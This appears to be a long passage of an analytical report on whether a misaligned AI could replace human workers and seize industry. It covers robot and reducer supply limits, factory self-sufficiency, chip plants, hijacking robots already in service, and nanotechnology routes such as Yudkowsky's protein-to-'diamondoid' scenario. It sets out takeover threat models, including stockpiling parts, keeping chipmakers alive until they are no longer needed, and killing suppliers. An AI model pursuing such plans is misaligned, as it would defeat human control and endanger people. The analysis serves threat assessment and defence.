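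Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, without a treaty, so that they can keep selling to the US market. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, find that adoption is still uneven worldwide. The funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of companies supplying synthetic DNA or the machines to make it will screen both orders and customers. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add that buying DNA should stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers.

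Screening DNA orders has an advantage over the checks on ordinary manufacturing. The order itself can reveal a danger, so a supplier could refuse it even from a company with an excellent reputation.

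## Whether machines could replace the people in the supply chain

GPT-5 chose the mixtures for Ginkgo's protein experiments, but people had to load the machines. Most automated industry still depends on people for jobs like that. To run industry without them, an AI would need machines that could do all of those jobs in mines, power stations and factories, and build their own replacements. Companies are increasing robot production so quickly that the number of robots may not be the main obstacle for long. But few of today's humanoid robots do useful factory work, and they depend on parts and chips that only a few firms can make.

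### Lights-out factories

A "lights-out" factory can run in the dark because nobody works there. Roger Smith, the chairman of General Motors (GM), tried to create one in Saginaw, Michigan, in the 1980s to keep up with Japanese carmakers. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* reports that the robots couldn't tell car models apart, put bumpers on or paint properly. The project went far over budget, and GM eventually shut the factory.

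GM was partly too early, since robots now do most of the painting and cameras can easily tell one car model from another. But fitting bumpers is part of final assembly, which still relies heavily on people.

*Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies automate most where the work is repetitive and precise, the surroundings are predictable, and they make enough of a product to pay for the machines. Electronics and cars fit best. One example is a car plant that Chang'An opened in Chongqing in 2024, with more than 2,000 robots and automated vehicles. It assembles a car every minute, about the same rate as Hyundai's plant in Georgia, and could "theoretically" run without any human labour. Such a plant might well make cars for hours with nobody on the floor, but it still needs people to repair the robots.

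The Japanese company FANUC has probably come closest to machines that reproduce themselves. Since 2001, robots at one of its plants have helped make other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days without supervision. But other firms supply some of the parts that are hardest to make, including gears for the robots' joints, and people still have to maintain the plant.

Siemens's factory in Amberg, Germany, produces around 20 times as much as when it opened in 1989, with about the same number of workers, according to The Economist. The workers monitor and control production from computers attached to the machines. The increase in output is about the same as in Binder's example, where people do one task in 20, but the factory still needs those people.

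Most factories are much less automated. In 2024 the world had one industrial robot for about every 56 manufacturing workers. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 press release from the International Federation of Robotics, reports that the number in use reached 5 million in 2025, more than double the figure seven years earlier. The federation expects annual installations to grow from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. That is far slower than the yearly doubling in Binder's model, but the forecast reflects demand for today's robots, which can do only a narrow range of jobs.

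Robots have become easier to switch between jobs. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, used robots to fit the home button on older models and later had them install microchips. An AI in charge of a plant could make a change like that largely through software. But both jobs involve putting a small part in the right place, and new software wouldn't help the same robots mine copper or replace a transformer.

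### How many robots the world could make

Denain and Rivière estimated the world's output of five types of robot in 2025, and how quickly it had been doubling since 2022:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
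| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Humanoids have the fastest growth, but they started from almost nothing, and buyers have mostly wanted them for research or marketing. If the trend continued, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider that projection much more speculative than the projections for other robots.

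They also worked out which parts would run out first if production grew. The world makes enough cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings for far more robots than anyone is planning. The tightest limit comes from high-precision reducers, gears that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the fairly simple humanoid in their calculation needs six, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. The limit is the same for cycloidal reducers, another kind, because the world makes 2 million a year and each robot needs four.

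This limit is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. It is a theoretical maximum, because an AI that diverted every reducer to humanoids would have none left for other machines, such as new robotic arms. Dexterous hands could also lower the limit. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (the devices that move its joints) in each hand, and if enough manufacturers built similar hands, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers.

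Suppliers should be able to raise the limit, since reducers are much easier to make than chips. Their makers work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière regard a fourfold increase in output by 2030 as a reasonable minimum, and think a surge in demand could bring a 10- to 30-fold increase. Other parts would then start to limit production. The world currently makes enough torque sensors for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million.

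One estimate of robot production in 2030 assumes that demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots have become able to do most manual work. Under this estimate, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Making 5 to 10 million a year is plausible, and more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with around 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

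The robot zones in *AI 2027* produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. That is more than Denain and Rivière consider plausible even two years later. Superintelligent management might still make that rate possible, but it would have to speed up the makers of gears and sensors as well as the robot factories.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI running. Even at ten million robots a year, a few years of production would be enough to replace them if each robot could do one person's job and lasted for several years. So what each robot can do matters more than how many the world can make.

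### What humanoids were doing in late 2026

Production of humanoid robots has more than doubled since 2025. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

Other counts differ widely. For the first half of the year, Counterpoint's figure was 22,000, while TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) quotes the head of a Chinese industry body as saying China alone had shipped more than 40,000. The counts may cover different kinds of machine. Grant-Chapman and colleagues also warn that Chinese firms have reasons to exaggerate, because buyers can claim subsidies and start-ups like to advertise large orders.

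Few of these robots work in manufacturing. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that 13% of shipments in the first half went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, about 4,000 robots in total. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting data to train other robots. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and public spaces. TechNode says that over 70% of the robots in its lower count were for industrial and commercial use, but "commercial" could include robots that greet customers in shops.

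The share doing practical work seems to be rising. IDC (2026), another market research firm, reports that more than 85% of humanoids in 2025 went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. It expects annual shipments to pass 510,000 by 2030. That is about a third of the low end of Denain and Rivière's range, presumably because IDC doesn't assume robots will suddenly become able to do most manual work.

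Some manufacturers can already build small robots quickly. Zhang (2026), in *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, reports that the Chinese company PrimeBOT raised its total output of consumer robots from 5,000 to 10,000 in two weeks. At that rate, it would make about 130,000 a year. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, says that production is no longer the main difficulty for China's humanoid industry. The next test is whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making so many.

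Factories are starting to find out whether humanoid robots can replace their workers. AGIBOT, the largest humanoid maker, has groups of robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. UBTECH, which sells mainly to car and electronics manufacturers, has raised its 2026 target for its industrial model from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) reports that BMW is expanding its tests in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and in Leipzig. However, people are still faster than the robots, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

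UBTECH's founder has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, quotes this and describes most deployments as small trials of a single task. It also cites an estimate that a humanoid would be worth buying in China at 160,000 yuan, or two years of a worker's pay, but the average price is 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. At that efficiency, even an AI that ignored the price would need about two humanoids, and so two sets of scarce reducers, to replace each worker.

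### Whether hands or software are the problem

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, thinks humanoid companies are neglecting touch. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Companies often train their robots on videos of people doing tasks, which show where the fingers go but not how hard they press or whether an object is starting to slip. In an experiment Brooks describes, a person could pick up and light a match in a few seconds, but took about four times as long after researchers numbed the fingertips.

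He doesn't expect more training data of the same sort to solve this. AI learned to recognise speech and images from huge collections of recordings, but engineers had already spent decades working out how to capture sound and pictures well. Nobody has an equally good way to capture touch.

Others think control software is the main limit. Grant-Chapman and colleagues say that many tasks in humanoid demonstrations require a person to pilot the robot remotely. In those cases the robot's hardware can do the task, but its software can't yet do it alone. Denain and Rivière add that better software has often made up for simple hardware. The robotics company Physical Intelligence, for instance, has done high-precision tasks with plain grippers. Denain and Rivière also doubt that warehousing and light manufacturing need very dexterous hands.

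Surgery offers further evidence that sight can sometimes replace touch. For more than two decades, surgeons using the da Vinci robot had almost no sense of touch and stitched tissue by closely watching how it moved. But they had years of training, and the instruments were designed for a small set of movements.

Training data alone can also make a large difference. The American company Figure tested humanoid robots in 30 homes they hadn't seen before. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they succeeded in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. A factory needs a much higher success rate, and mistakes there, such as a badly fitted brake hose, can do more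 damage than mistakes in housework.

Software therefore seems to be the bigger limit for most tasks at the moment. Brooks's argument is strongest for work such as connecting cables and inserting small parts, which MERICS lists among the tasks that are difficult for Chinese humanoids. Maintenance involves a lot of this work, often in awkward places where a robot can't see its fingers. These are also the jobs people still do in highly automated factories, so touch could matter more for running a plant without people than the share of manual work that depends on it would suggest.

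How quickly an AI could replace people depends a good deal on whether robots are limited by their software or their hardware. If software is the limit, a better AI could make existing robots much more useful almost overnight. If robots need new sensors and hands, someone would have to design them, set up production and fit them to the robots, with all the delays of making a new product.

### Robots that people already own

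Robots that need only better software could also be easier to turn against their owners. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if an adversary, such as a government or a misaligned AI, gained control of robots already at work. They warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from acting for that adversary. They worry most about robots that can move freely, handle objects skilfully, and carry enough computing power to run a very capable AI.

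For now, a misaligned AI would gain little productive capacity by hijacking robots, though they could do harm well before they could replace a workforce. Most of the world's robots are vacuum cleaners and drones, which can't run a mine or repair a power station. Industrial arms are far more useful, but they stand in one place and need people to supply and maintain them, so an AI that took them over could only run the plant as built. There are still only tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and many of them are in theme parks and laboratories.

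That would change if companies put millions of capable humanoid robots into factories, mines and power stations. The AI would then have a workforce that others had already bought, trained and put in place. Vermeer and colleagues point out that if robots had already taken over these jobs, there might be too few skilled people left to repair the damage after an attack.

Vermeer and colleagues propose giving each robot only the abilities its job requires, and limiting its strength and speed where possible. Robots would accept software updates only while plugged in at an authorised station, and people would keep a separate, secure way to direct them or shut them down. Governments might also ban the most capable robots from sensitive places. Vermeer and colleagues admit that nearly all restrictions on what robots can do have an economic cost, because a robot that can do many jobs is both more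 useful and more dangerous.

Controls on updates would do little in Christiano's scenario, where the owner has authorised the AI to run the robots. Limiting what the robots can do would still help, as would giving people a way to shut them down that the AI couldn't block. But the scenario assumes owners want the most capable robots they can get, so they would be reluctant to accept those limits.

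### How much of itself a factory can make

Even a perfect robot workforce would need a constant supply of parts. A production system's closure is the share of its parts and materials that it can make itself. A bakery has almost no closure, since it can't make ovens or grow wheat. The world economy has complete closure, but only with billions of people working in it.

A NASA study in the summer of 1980 examined whether a factory on the Moon could build copies of itself, though NASA never built one. The team imagined landing a "seed" of about 100 tonnes, whose robots would mine and refine lunar soil, then make and assemble the parts for a second factory, all in about a year. For full closure, the factory would have to make every kind of part it needed, in large enough quantities and fast enough. The team thought 90–96% closure might be achievable. The rest would have to come from Earth, including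 light but difficult items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

The RepRap project tried self-replication on a much smaller scale. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started it in 2005 to develop a 3D printer that could print its own parts. By 2008 the printer could make about half of its parts, not counting nuts and bolts. People bought the motors, electronics and metal rods, and assembled the printer by hand. The project estimated that enthusiasts had built about 4,500 printers within two and a half years. That was fast, but it relied on cheap parts from ordinary industry and on thousands of people who enjoyed assembling the printers.

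A plant that can make most of its own parts can still depend heavily on outside suppliers. Suppose a 10,000-tonne plant can make 96% of itself by weight. Each copy still needs 400 tonnes of parts from outside, and these are likely to be the hardest to make, because the plant would already be making the easier ones. If the number of plants started at one and doubled every year, the tenth year would add 512 plants and require about 205,000 tonnes of outside parts.

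Raising closure to 99% would cut the imports for each copy to 100 tonnes, but if the number of copies doubled every year, total imports would be back at the old level two years later. Measuring closure by weight can also understate the need for imports, because controllers make up a tiny part of a plant's weight but the plant can't run without them.

An AI could delay the problem by stockpiling parts. In this example, 4,000 tonnes would be enough for three years of doubling but not for a fourth. Stockpiling works best for parts that are small, light and long-lasting, which include many chips. Closure becomes critical only when the AI can no longer buy parts, either because its suppliers refuse to deal with it or because it has killed them.

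Even for a country with a manufacturing base as enormous as China's, the last few parts of a humanoid robot can be hard to make. According to MERICS, China has 63% of the key companies in the global supply chain for humanoid parts. But Germany's Schaeffler and two Japanese firms, THK and NSK, supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. Most of the major Chinese robot makers also rely on Nvidia for chips or software. China is rapidly replacing foreign hardware, and an AI that controlled its factories could presumably continue that work. It would still have to set up production of each missing part and of the machines that make it.

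### Chip plants

Chips are the most serious gap in closure for an AI, because it can't run without them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that a small number of plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that only a handful of suppliers make the fast memory and the most advanced lithography machines the industry needs. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the Barnett who runs Mechanize.)

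Lithography machines use light to print a chip's circuits onto a disc of silicon. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that can print with it. Each machine produces the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, then directs it onto the silicon with a series of extremely smooth mirrors. A machine has around 100,000 parts and costs roughly $200 million or more. ASML depends on other specialists, including the German firms Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the lasers.

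ASML delivered its first prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machines in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use the technology for large-scale production until about 2019. Barnett calls chipmaking one of the most complex industrial processes ever developed, and says that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. An AI that took over the existing plants would already have a working process, but it would have to keep thousands of suppliers going or learn to make what they make.

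Building another plant takes years even for the most experienced company. TSMC began work on its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production in late 2024. The project ran late, which TSMC blamed partly on a shortage of skilled workers, and it brought experienced people from Taiwan to help install the equipment. TSMC already had the designs, the money and access to ASML's machines, so an AI could go much faster only by speeding up construction and installation. It would also have to wait for ASML, which ships only a few dozen extreme ultraviolet machines a year.

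Chip plants are already highly automated in some ways. In a modern plant, vehicles on overhead tracks carry silicon discs between machines, and computers decide where each disc goes next. People mostly do maintenance and fault-finding, which rely heavily on tacit knowledge. Even if an AI learned these skills from the engineers, it would need robots that could carry out delicate repairs on very expensive machines.

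Chips account for only a small share of the capital in Binder's model, but they could still slow everything else down. If ASML could double its output only every three years, and the AI found no way around its machines, the supply of the best chips couldn't double every year for long, however fast steel and robot production grew.

Losing its chip plants would limit an AI's growth much sooner than it threatened its survival, because chips can last for years. Suppose an AI lost all its plants and 10% of its remaining chips failed each year. It would still have 59% of them after five years and 35% after ten. If it also learned to run on less computing, the loss might hardly affect it at first. Many plants make older kinds of chip, which would be good enough to control motors and valves. The AI could have a decade or more to rebuild the industry, provided it had robots that could do the work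 and enough electricity to run them.

Before that point, the AI would have good reason to protect the people who make chips. Taiwan makes most advanced chips, the best lithography machines come from the Netherlands, and Chinese companies build nearly all humanoid robots. If a takeover started a war between the countries in this supply chain, the AI could lose the industries it would find hardest to replace.

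## Whether nanotechnology offers a way round industry

If an AI could build machines out of molecules, and those machines could copy themselves, it would need today's industry only until it had the first few. After that, slow retooling, scarce gears and ASML's limited output would hardly matter. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could develop such machines, which is one reason they expect physical obstacles to cause it little delay.

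The nanotechnology in question is atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines would place molecules or atoms exactly where a design requires. Nobody has built a factory of this kind. Scientists have disagreed for 40 years about whether anyone could, and the best experimental evidence so far dates from 2026.

### From *Engines of Creation* to *Nanosystems*

The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in a 1959 lecture that people might one day arrange individual atoms. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, turned this into a research programme. In 1981 he proposed designing proteins that would hold reactive molecules in chosen positions. In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined tiny "assemblers" that could build a huge range of things, including more assemblers. He also raised the possibility of "grey goo", self-copying machines that consume the living world. Drexler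 has since said that this couldn't happen by accident, because somebody would have to design such machines deliberately, but a hostile AI might do so.

Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), describes something more like a factory than a swarm. He calculated that a mature system could position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, with each device carrying out more than a million operations a second. The system could make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours) and double its own productive capital in the same time.

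These figures depend on machines that can build more machines. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a single device placing a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to assemble it. Finishing in 10,000 seconds would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices, more than people could ever make one at a time. But if the devices could copy themselves, doubling in number every 10,000 seconds, a single device could grow to that number in 53 doublings, or about six days.

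*Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) points out that public discussion often confuses four technologies. A molecular machine has moving parts. An assembler guides chemical reactions, a manufacturing system coordinates many such machines, and a self-replicating system makes a working copy of itself. Having one doesn't give you the next. Chemists won a Nobel Prize in 2016 for molecular machines, for instance, but those machines don't build anything like a factory.

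Ventura also thinks that a realistic system would need prepared ingredients, energy, waste handling and a library of tested processes. An AI with such a system might therefore still depend on chemical suppliers. To do without industry, its molecular machines would need almost complete closure, as a robot factory would.

In the mid-2010s, Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing was possible even in principle. A report by the US National Academy of Sciences had identified no specific errors in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems would eventually be, or what they could make. Britain's Royal Society said it had seen no evidence that such machines were possible. The experts Open Philanthropy interviewed generally thought some form of the technology was plausible. Drexler and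 one other thought a dangerous version might be possible within a decade, given enough money and agreement on how to proceed, while the other three expected it to take longer.

### Proteins ordered by post

Yudkowsky's best-known takeover story combines Drexler's idea with commercial laboratories. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. A superintelligence could work out which proteins, out of an astronomical number of possible ones, would do the jobs it wanted.
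2. Companies already make proteins and DNA to order, so the AI wouldn't need a laboratory of its own to obtain them.
3. The right proteins could form a simple molecular machine, as they do in living cells.
4. That machine could help to build a better one from tougher materials, and after a few generations the AI would have machines like those in *Nanosystems*.

Yudkowsky has called the final product "diamondoid bacteria". Diamondoids are molecules whose carbon atoms form cages, as in diamond. Designers of tiny machines like them because they are extremely stiff, though some use "diamondoid" for any stiff material.

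The first premise looks more plausible than when Yudkowsky started telling the story. Critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how a protein folds. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them. But a protein's shape doesn't fully determine what it will do, and a machine needs many proteins that work together. GPT-5 needed six rounds of experiments just to improve the recipe for making one well-known protein, although a far better model might need fewer.

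The second premise is true, though many suppliers screen orders. The third is true of cells, and people can already design simple proteins that fit together.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because nobody has used a soft machine made of protein to build a stiff one that could build others. Proteins mostly work in water, but the reactive parts of a diamond-like machine would have to be kept away from water and air. Richard Jones, a physicist who studies soft materials, told Open Philanthropy that he doubted people could get from soft machines to stiff ones. Drexler thinks they can, and prefers to start with soft materials. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was more enthusiastic about starting with microscopes that move atoms one by one. Experts disagree about where to start, so the route from protein to diamond can't be very clear. A superintelligence might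 find a route, but AlphaFold's success is little evidence that one exists.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's most famous critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In a 2001 article for Scientific American, he objected that a chemical reaction involves about ten atoms in a very small space, and that a machine that had to control them all would need more fingers than could fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The fingers would also be "sticky", because they would be made of atoms themselves, and the atom they were carrying might stay stuck to them.

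*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) summarises Drexler's replies. Drexler agreed that ten fingers wouldn't fit, but said his designs didn't need them, since a tip only a few atoms wide could bring one reactive molecule to the right place. In answer to the objection about stickiness, he cited experiments that had already placed single atoms.

The two men argued again in Chemical & Engineering News in 2003. Drexler pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in cells, work without fingers. Smalley answered that they need water, and that chemistry in water can't make things like steel or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that his factories would work without liquid, using a different kind of chemistry, and Smalley ended by accusing him of frightening children.

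Drexler had the stronger case in this exchange. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes Moriarty as saying that Smalley "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis" (the use of mechanical force to make molecules react at a chosen spot). Moriarty says this even though he doubts that anyone could scale the technique up to make large objects from any material they liked. But refuting Smalley's two objections shows only that they don't rule the factory out.

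Jones's objections are harder to dismiss. His book *Soft Machines* (2004) explains that very small machines face different physical conditions from large ones. For them, water is effectively as thick as treacle. Randomly moving molecules constantly knock them about, and surfaces attract each other so strongly that parts tend to stick together. Cells make use of these conditions, whereas gears and bearings would have to work in spite of them. In a cell, random motion brings the pieces of a molecular machine together, and stickiness holds them in place.

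Drexler's answer is to use stiff materials and keep the machinery in a vacuum, where no liquid can jostle it. *Nanosystems* calculates how far the parts would still vibrate, and Rintamaki thinks it deals with many of Jones's criticisms rigorously. But a vacuum doesn't remove heat. Drexler's list of capabilities includes cooling a one-cubic-centimetre system that gives off 100 kilowatts, as much as 50 electric heaters. His calculations may well be right, but nobody has made the parts they describe or tested their surfaces.

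Supporters often point to living cells. A bacterium is a self-copying system of molecular machines, and under good conditions a population can double within hours. That proves that physics allows such systems and that they can run on simple ingredients. Ventura adds that evolution has tested only some of the possible designs. That's surely true, but many of the untested designs wouldn't work.

The example of the cell therefore supports the early part of Yudkowsky's story much better than the end. Cells build with soft materials in water, using machinery that evolved over billions of years, and they can't make a computer chip or a steel beam. An AI might engineer cells to produce useful chemicals and materials, as biotechnology companies already do, but it would still need ordinary factories to turn them into machines.

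### What people have built atom by atom

In 1990 Don Eigler's team at IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell the company's name in 35 xenon atoms. The microscope moves a very sharp tip over a surface and measures the tiny electric current between them, and the tip can also push atoms around. In 2003 a Japanese group used a related microscope to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back by mechanical force alone.

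Rintamaki proposes five milestones on the way to atomically precise manufacturing: any mechanosynthesis, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. By 2024 researchers had clearly reached only the first.

The most important recent work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that wants to sell three-dimensional manufacturing with atomic precision. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon, using specially designed molecules as tools. Each tool carries two carbon atoms, which bond to the silicon when the tool and the silicon come close enough. When the two separate, the carbon stays on the silicon.

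The team made a pattern of 18 carbon atoms in the shape of an X. It also added carbon to carbon, building two four-atom chains side by side in four steps:

| Step | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% |

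These are excellent results for placing atoms by force, and the patterns lasted for days or weeks at the experiment's temperature of about −269 °C. But multiplying the four rates gives only about a 70% chance of completing all eight atoms without a mistake. The robot arm Drexler designed in *Nanosystems* has about 4 million atoms, which would take 2 million steps at two atoms a step. For an even chance of making no mistakes, the failure rate would have to be about one in 3 million steps. Even at one atom a minute, nonstop, the arm would take more than seven years to build.

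A real machine could probably tolerate some misplaced atoms, and people might learn to correct mistakes as they build. CBN has made a start on correcting them. In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) removed a stray silicon atom that an earlier step had left on the surface.

Their results also show that Smalley's sticky fingers were a real problem, but chemists could work on it. On bare silicon, the tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The team then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, and the team used it to take out about ten atoms in an L shape. Cowie and colleagues used the original tool to do the opposite, adding carbon, by coating the silicon with hydrogen and exposing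 only the sites where they wanted the carbon.

According to Future Timeline (2026), Damian Allis, a chemist at the company, said he had worked on the theory for more than 22 years before he could report such experiments.

Other laboratories find this work difficult too. In *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026), Moriarty's group reviews two decades of its own experiments. The group built small clusters of copper by dropping atoms from the tip of a microscope. The tip often released a clump instead of one atom, so several clean single-atom deposits in a row were "the exception rather than the norm", though the paper notes that another group had done much better over hundreds of attempts. The main difficulty is the tip, whose exact shape is usually unknown and can change whenever it touches something.

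AI has started to do some of this work. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee trained a model to move carbon monoxide molecules across copper. The model learned which settings worked best and arranged 37 molecules into a lattice. At times the molecules started moving the wrong way, probably because the microscope's tip had changed, and a person had to restore the tip before the model could continue. *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (Adrien, 2026) reports that an AI at the same laboratory spent more than 25 hours moving molecules one by one to make a structure with chosen electronic properties. Sliding molecules across a surface is also much easier than building upwards with strong bonds.

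Song Fengqi, a physicist at Nanjing University, thinks atomic-scale manufacturing could start a new wave of industry within ten years (高, 2026, *专家共议原子级制造 10年内或将迎来产业发展新浪潮*). His examples include sheets of material one atom thick and ways to process chips without damaging them. These would be valuable, but they don't copy themselves, and the existing chip industry would be an obvious customer.

### The case against "diamondoid bacteria"

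A computational physicist who writes online as titotal investigated Yudkowsky's phrase in 2023 and found that no scientist seemed to have used it. The idea did, however, have a real research programme behind it. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who built on Drexler's work, started the Nanofactory Collaboration to make diamond structures by mechanosynthesis. They planned to build simple structures, then complex ones, then many at once, and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

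As far as titotal could tell, the collaboration published only theory and simulations. One paper simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. Two of these tools would fuse if they met end to end. When the best version pulled away from the diamond, it took the carbon with it four times out of five. A later paper used a more detailed simulation and found that the same tool worked every time. titotal found this hard to believe, because leaving the carbon behind required more energy than taking it away. A commenter suggested that the earlier paper had left out the energy of vibrating atoms. Specialists could therefore disagree about whether the most basic step would work, even after simulating it.

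Only one experimental team, Moriarty's, joined the collaboration. He told titotal that the team gave up on diamond after ten months. Diamond surfaces were so hard to work with that apparently only one group had ever imaged the atoms on the surface in question, and without an image nobody could check whether a step had worked. His team moved to silicon and learned to flip pairs of atoms back and forth. Alonso Perez and colleagues report that in hundreds of attempts on the ordinary silicon surface, they never flipped one pair without disturbing a neighbour.

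titotal concluded that the research was "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories would take at least 60 years at the current rate, if they were possible. CBN's results have overtaken the first part of this verdict. titotal wrote that placing even one pair of carbon atoms had turned out to be too hard, and three years later a company whose scientists include Freitas and Merkle had placed hundreds. Their tool also holds its carbon on a germanium atom in a diamond-like cage, much as the simulated one did, so the theory was more useful than titotal thought. But they succeeded on silicon, and titotal's doubts about diamond still stand.

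The main reply was that we can't infer much from any of this about a superintelligence. One commenter complained that titotal had mostly examined what human researchers could do in the near future, whereas Yudkowsky's claim was about a mind far beyond theirs. titotal asked what could count as evidence against such a claim if the physical difficulties didn't.

The physical difficulties are good evidence about which problems an AI would have to solve, but the number of years people have spent on them is much weaker evidence of how hard an AI would find them, because very few people were trying. Ten months of work on diamond by one experimental team can't show how an AI would do if it could think about the problem continuously and use as much equipment as it could buy.

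Other commenters thought an AI wouldn't need diamond-like machines to kill people, because it could use engineered organisms. A critic answered that supporters of a claim should lose some confidence when the mechanism they have cited for years turns out to be doubtful, even if they can name another. He compared them to someone who insists that a ship's boilers will explode and, when an expert says the boilers are fine, predicts that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. A defender replied that the real claim was that the ship would be sabotaged, and the boilers were only an example of how.

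The critic is right that the claim should lose some support, but how much depends on the number of other routes and whether they share the same weakness. The two mechanisms also aren't interchangeable for an AI that needs an industry, because an organism that killed people wouldn't replace the workers the AI still depended on. One commenter proposed engineered cells that make diamond or carbon nanotubes. These would at least produce useful materials, but the AI would still have to assemble them into machines.

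### Which steps need experiments

An AI could do much of the design by simulation, but accuracy is a more serious limit than speed. Nobody can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for more than a few particles, so chemists use approximations. titotal pointed out that good simulations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, but as a commenter replied, an AI could easily wait that long.

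With CBN's tool, for example, it took experiments to show whether the carbon would stay on the silicon. When the tool pulls away, either the carbon's bond to the tool or its bond to the silicon has to break. Blue and colleagues calculated the strengths of these bonds as 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts respectively, a difference of less than 1%, and they acknowledge that so small a gap makes the outcome hard to predict. Although the bond to the tool was slightly stronger in the calculation, the carbon nearly always stayed on the silicon in experiments on the hydrogen-coated surface.

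Theory worked much better when the difference was larger. The team calculated that swapping the germanium atom for carbon would make the tool better at removing silicon, and it did. An AI with more accurate approximations could presumably decide more of these cases without a test. It would still need experiments to settle the close ones and to discover effects it hadn't thought to simulate. In Blue and colleagues' experiments, some silicon atoms rearranged after a neighbour was removed, and one group seems to have done so while the microscope was taking the picture.

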